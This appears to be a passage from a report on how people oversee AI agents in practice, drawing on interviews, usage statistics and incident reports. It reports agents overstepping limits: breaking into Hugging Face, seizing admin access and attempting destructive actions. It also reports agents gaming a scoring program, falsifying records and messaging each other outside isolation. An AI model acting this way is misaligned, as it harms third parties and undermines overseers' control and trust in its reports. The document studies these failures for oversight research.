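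The group leader could try something similar by asking a colleague to slip a few faulty drafts into her queue each week and tell her afterwards which ones she approved. After a few months she would have her own detection rate, at least for the kinds of error her colleague had thought of.

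## Field studies and incident reports

Field researchers can observe what people do when they have deadlines and no experimenter is instructing them, and this often differs from what laws and design proposals assume. They can rarely measure how well someone oversees an agent, because nobody at work plants errors and counts the ones the overseer misses.

### What developers do with coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. They found four kinds of oversight work:

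| Kind of work | What developers did | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Prior control | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Advance constraint |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces | Advance constraint, with approval of the plan |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking too long | Interruption |
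| Later review | Read the new code, looked at test results and asked for fixes | Approval, if nobody is using the code yet |

Developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work after it finished. Much of this review happens before the code affects anyone, so it is more than after-the-fact correction. If an agent finishes at noon and the developer finds a fault at two, she can still keep the fault out of the product. Her review is too late only to prevent things the agent did while working, such as deleting a file.

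The developers rarely monitored an agent live, since most gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. When they did notice a mistake partway through, they had trouble correcting it. One developer said that redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting is a nuisance with code, but it would not take back the replies that a research-group leader's agent had already sent.

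Developers varied a lot in how much they controlled their agents in advance. One constantly improved a file of instructions and considered it the most important asset in the project. Another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives. A third used an agent that a different team had set up, and had no say in which model it ran.

Developers used four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

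Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since every fix can change code elsewhere and leave developers feeling they have to review everything again. But a test that a person has checked is a better shortcut than a plan, because it gives some evidence independent of the agent, while a plan only describes what the agent was supposed to do. Developers also had sensible reasons for relaxing their oversight. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, and another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

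Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were describing their own habits. The interviews date from July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents short tasks. People who now leave agents running for hours have more to monitor and may be even less likely to watch.

### A right answer from one fly

An observer can notice things that people would not report in an interview. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to work out from video how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory usually calculates an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group.

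The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the correct ones to pass. The team only found out by going through the agent's steps that it had used one fly, which happened to move at about the average speed, to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on. An agent that measures only the third fly gets 5, which is also the average, but if it measures only the last fly in the next experiment, it will report 8. The team was building a test, so they could compare the agent's answer with a known one. Scientists using the same agent for new research would have no known answer, so they would have to check its method.

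Developers who rely on passing tests would have accepted the fly result. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on whether the method will be used again. A group leader need not care how an agent found the right hour for a single meeting, but one correct booking is little evidence that the same method will work on the next hundred requests.

The lead researcher also had a check for a different task, in which the agent labelled when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted their positions and looked for two lines moving in opposite directions. This took seconds and didn't require understanding the agent. But the plot could still look fine if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when one programming language counts from zero and another from one.

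### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term refers to the part of a car that buckles in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the passengers. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and its makers, at the person's expense.

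Passi and Singh think this could happen to users of AI agents who can do little more than pause them. Suppose the group leader's provider knows that its model confuses people with the same surname, and her university's computing department has switched on attachments for everyone, but neither has told her. When the manuscript reaches the journalist, both can point out that she was the named overseer and had clicked on a notice telling her to check important replies.

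The term doesn't fit every overseer who gets the blame. If she knew about the surnames and removed the ten-minute delay because it annoyed her, she had some control and gave it up. The test is whether she had the information, time and permissions to prevent the leak.

Passi and Singh want organisations to avoid creating moral crumple zones by deciding beforehand who can halt an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records or demand that it redo its work. They also want employers to count oversight as part of someone's job and give them time for it, instead of adding it to a full workload. Their fieldwork supports the claim that checking an agent's method takes expertise and effort. It doesn't show how often organisations blame people unfairly, which would require following actual failures through to any disciplinary action.

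### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Companies that sell agents can observe far more users than an interviewer can, though in less depth. Anthropic measured how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
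| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as slight, and it is four percentage points, though that nearly doubles the rate.

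Suppose an agent takes ten actions in each of 100 turns. Someone who approves each action makes 1,000 decisions, while someone who interrupts 9% of turns steps in only nine times. The second person may still have caught everything that mattered, but the figures can't show this because nobody recorded which turns contained errors or whether the interruptions came in time.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. When Claude sorted a sample of them by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone. The comparison may also be misleading because people who distrusted the agent could have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

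*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with it. More often, they asked for corrections after the agent had finished. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic had found the opposite on complex tasks, where Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it. The difference matters for control because a user who expects the agent to ask when it is unsure may watch it less closely.

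Users who switch from approving an agent's actions to interrupting them replace one kind of control with another. Interrupting works well for edits that a developer can reverse, but much less well for sending an email, which can't be undone. How much control users give up also depends on how carefully they were approving actions before.

### What an approval rate can show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

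The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Anthropic has stronger evidence from an experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands researchers slipped in. People reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those the agent proposes. They may pay more attention to plans, or they may find more in them to disagree with. Either way, users seem to exercise more judgment when approving a plan than when approving a single command.

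By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. In August, Anthropic made an automated check the default on most individual and team plans. It reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

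In Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The lower rate with the automated check is encouraging, but users chose their own settings, a model graded the harm, and Anthropic sells a product that is more useful when it interrupts people less. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

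The user gets no chance to refuse an action that the check wrongly allows, which is true of any program that selects what a person reviews.

### How much review agents need

Counting reviews doesn't show whether people review an agent's work too much or too little. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Agents may have made fewer mistakes, or staff may have noticed fewer of them. The first explanation is more likely because the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months.

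Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because people do not want to approve several hundred steps. Claude classified each tool call separately, and it could not see whether someone reviewed the result later.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents to see what a reviewer could have found. The original error typically appeared 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases (about 60 runs), no agent acted on the evidence.

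The median gap between the error and its visible effect was two thirds of the run, which suggests that a reviewer who reads only the final answer often misses an earlier chance to catch the error. These were test runs without a human overseer, so they don't show what a person would have noticed.

### What overseeing does to the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. Bainbridge made the point that operators get out of practice, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to critical thinking, since people who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and doubt their first answer. They also worry about a feedback loop, because developers train models on people's feedback and careless approvals could make future agents worse.

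Overseers could plausibly lose skill when agents do the work, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Much of it comes from studies of older automation or of people using chatbots. For example, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model does not show that those people would miss more errors in an agent's work. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same overseers before and after several months of overseeing agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work themselves.

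In interviews, one developer who wanted to make a tiny change, such as a different font size, described spending a long time understanding the agent's code first. But people also struggle with code that a colleague wrote, so the difficulty may come from unfamiliarity rather than lost ability. Another developer had learned what the agent usually got right and wrong. Overseers may therefore get better at knowing where to look for mistakes but worse at fixing them.

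Fatigue is a separate problem from skill loss. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a drop too quick for skill loss to explain. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, which could help. Preserving skill requires other measures, such as having overseers regularly do some of the work without an agent.

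Overseers can also lose interest. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition and didn't know whether their corrections made any difference. A new filter let them choose more interesting conversations, but they still didn't know whether their corrections mattered.

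The tutors' doubt was justified, as the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, wanting to check its quality before it affected students. For most of the term, the tutors could detect errors but not correct the system that made them. A better screen could not have solved this problem, though eight tutors on one course can't show how common it is.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

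Incident reports can prove that a particular failure is possible, and sometimes reveal why the people in charge didn't prevent it, but they can't show how common such failures are. This is because many cases never lead to a report, such as when a group leader stops a leak or when nobody notices that students are being refused.

In July 2026, during a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to see what the models could do. The incident therefore doesn't reliably show how often customers' agents would behave this way. It is still good evidence about people overseeing a very capable system.

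METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents recruited and instructed one another, so their actions shouldn't be counted as 700 independent failures.

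The investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the following dates come from the company's own technical report. OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a security test, and the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. |
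| 5 July | After a shared service failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | The security tests resumed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | Staff noticed suspicious activity and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had an alarm and a way to stop the test. They had enough time to prevent the break-in, but they misjudged what the alarm meant. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of those messages.

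That decision looks worse in hindsight, because security tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity and no report lists the alarms that staff rightly ignored. OpenAI has since changed its procedures and, according to CyberScoop, will restrict network access during tests, monitor its models' reasoning more closely and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. A faster alert could have helped on 11 July, but the alert on 27 June had already worked.

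### Learning, stopping and undoing

To compare such events, it helps to ask when people learned what was happening, what they could still stop, and what they could undo. The table includes three actions that the automated check in Claude Code blocked inside Anthropic. In one, the agent was about to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive had failed. In another, it tried to shut down about two thousand groups of running programs and delete work in progress. In the third, someone had asked for permission to view billing information, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control.

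| Event | When people learned of it | What they could still stop | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over a shared service at OpenAI | Partly the next day, fully after nine days | The test, which staff let continue | The agents' access |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Activity on Hugging Face's systems, which its staff and their own agents stopped | Access through stolen credentials, but not the copying of private code |
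| Three blocked actions at Anthropic | When the agent asked, or from the record | Everything, since the check acted first | Nothing needed undoing |
| One fly stands in for the group | After the run, when the team read the steps | Any use of the result | The whole error, by redoing the analysis |

In the same incident, the victim can have some control over AI agents while the organisation responsible for them has none. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the agents' activity on Hugging Face's systems when the two companies' teams made contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already made this correction itself.

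At Anthropic, a program stopped all three actions before any harm occurred. People had decided beforehand what the program should block, so these cases are better evidence for setting limits in advance than for watching an agent. But Anthropic chose which successes to publish, and a list of blocked actions leaves out any that the program let through.

Undoing the damage at OpenAI was harder than revoking passwords. The internal model behind most of the attack was in training during the weeks when agents could exchange messages, and it may have learned the habit then. Taking the shared service offline did not remove anything the model had learned. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

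People also need accurate records to work out what to undo. METR found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified entries, all small-scale. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

Even an accurate record and a good backup may not be enough to undo an agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for him, sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for an answer. An overseer could restore the agent's memory to the moment before this mistake, but the account would still have the wrong name.

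Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again. An overseer would have had to find and change that plan or rule before restarting the agent.
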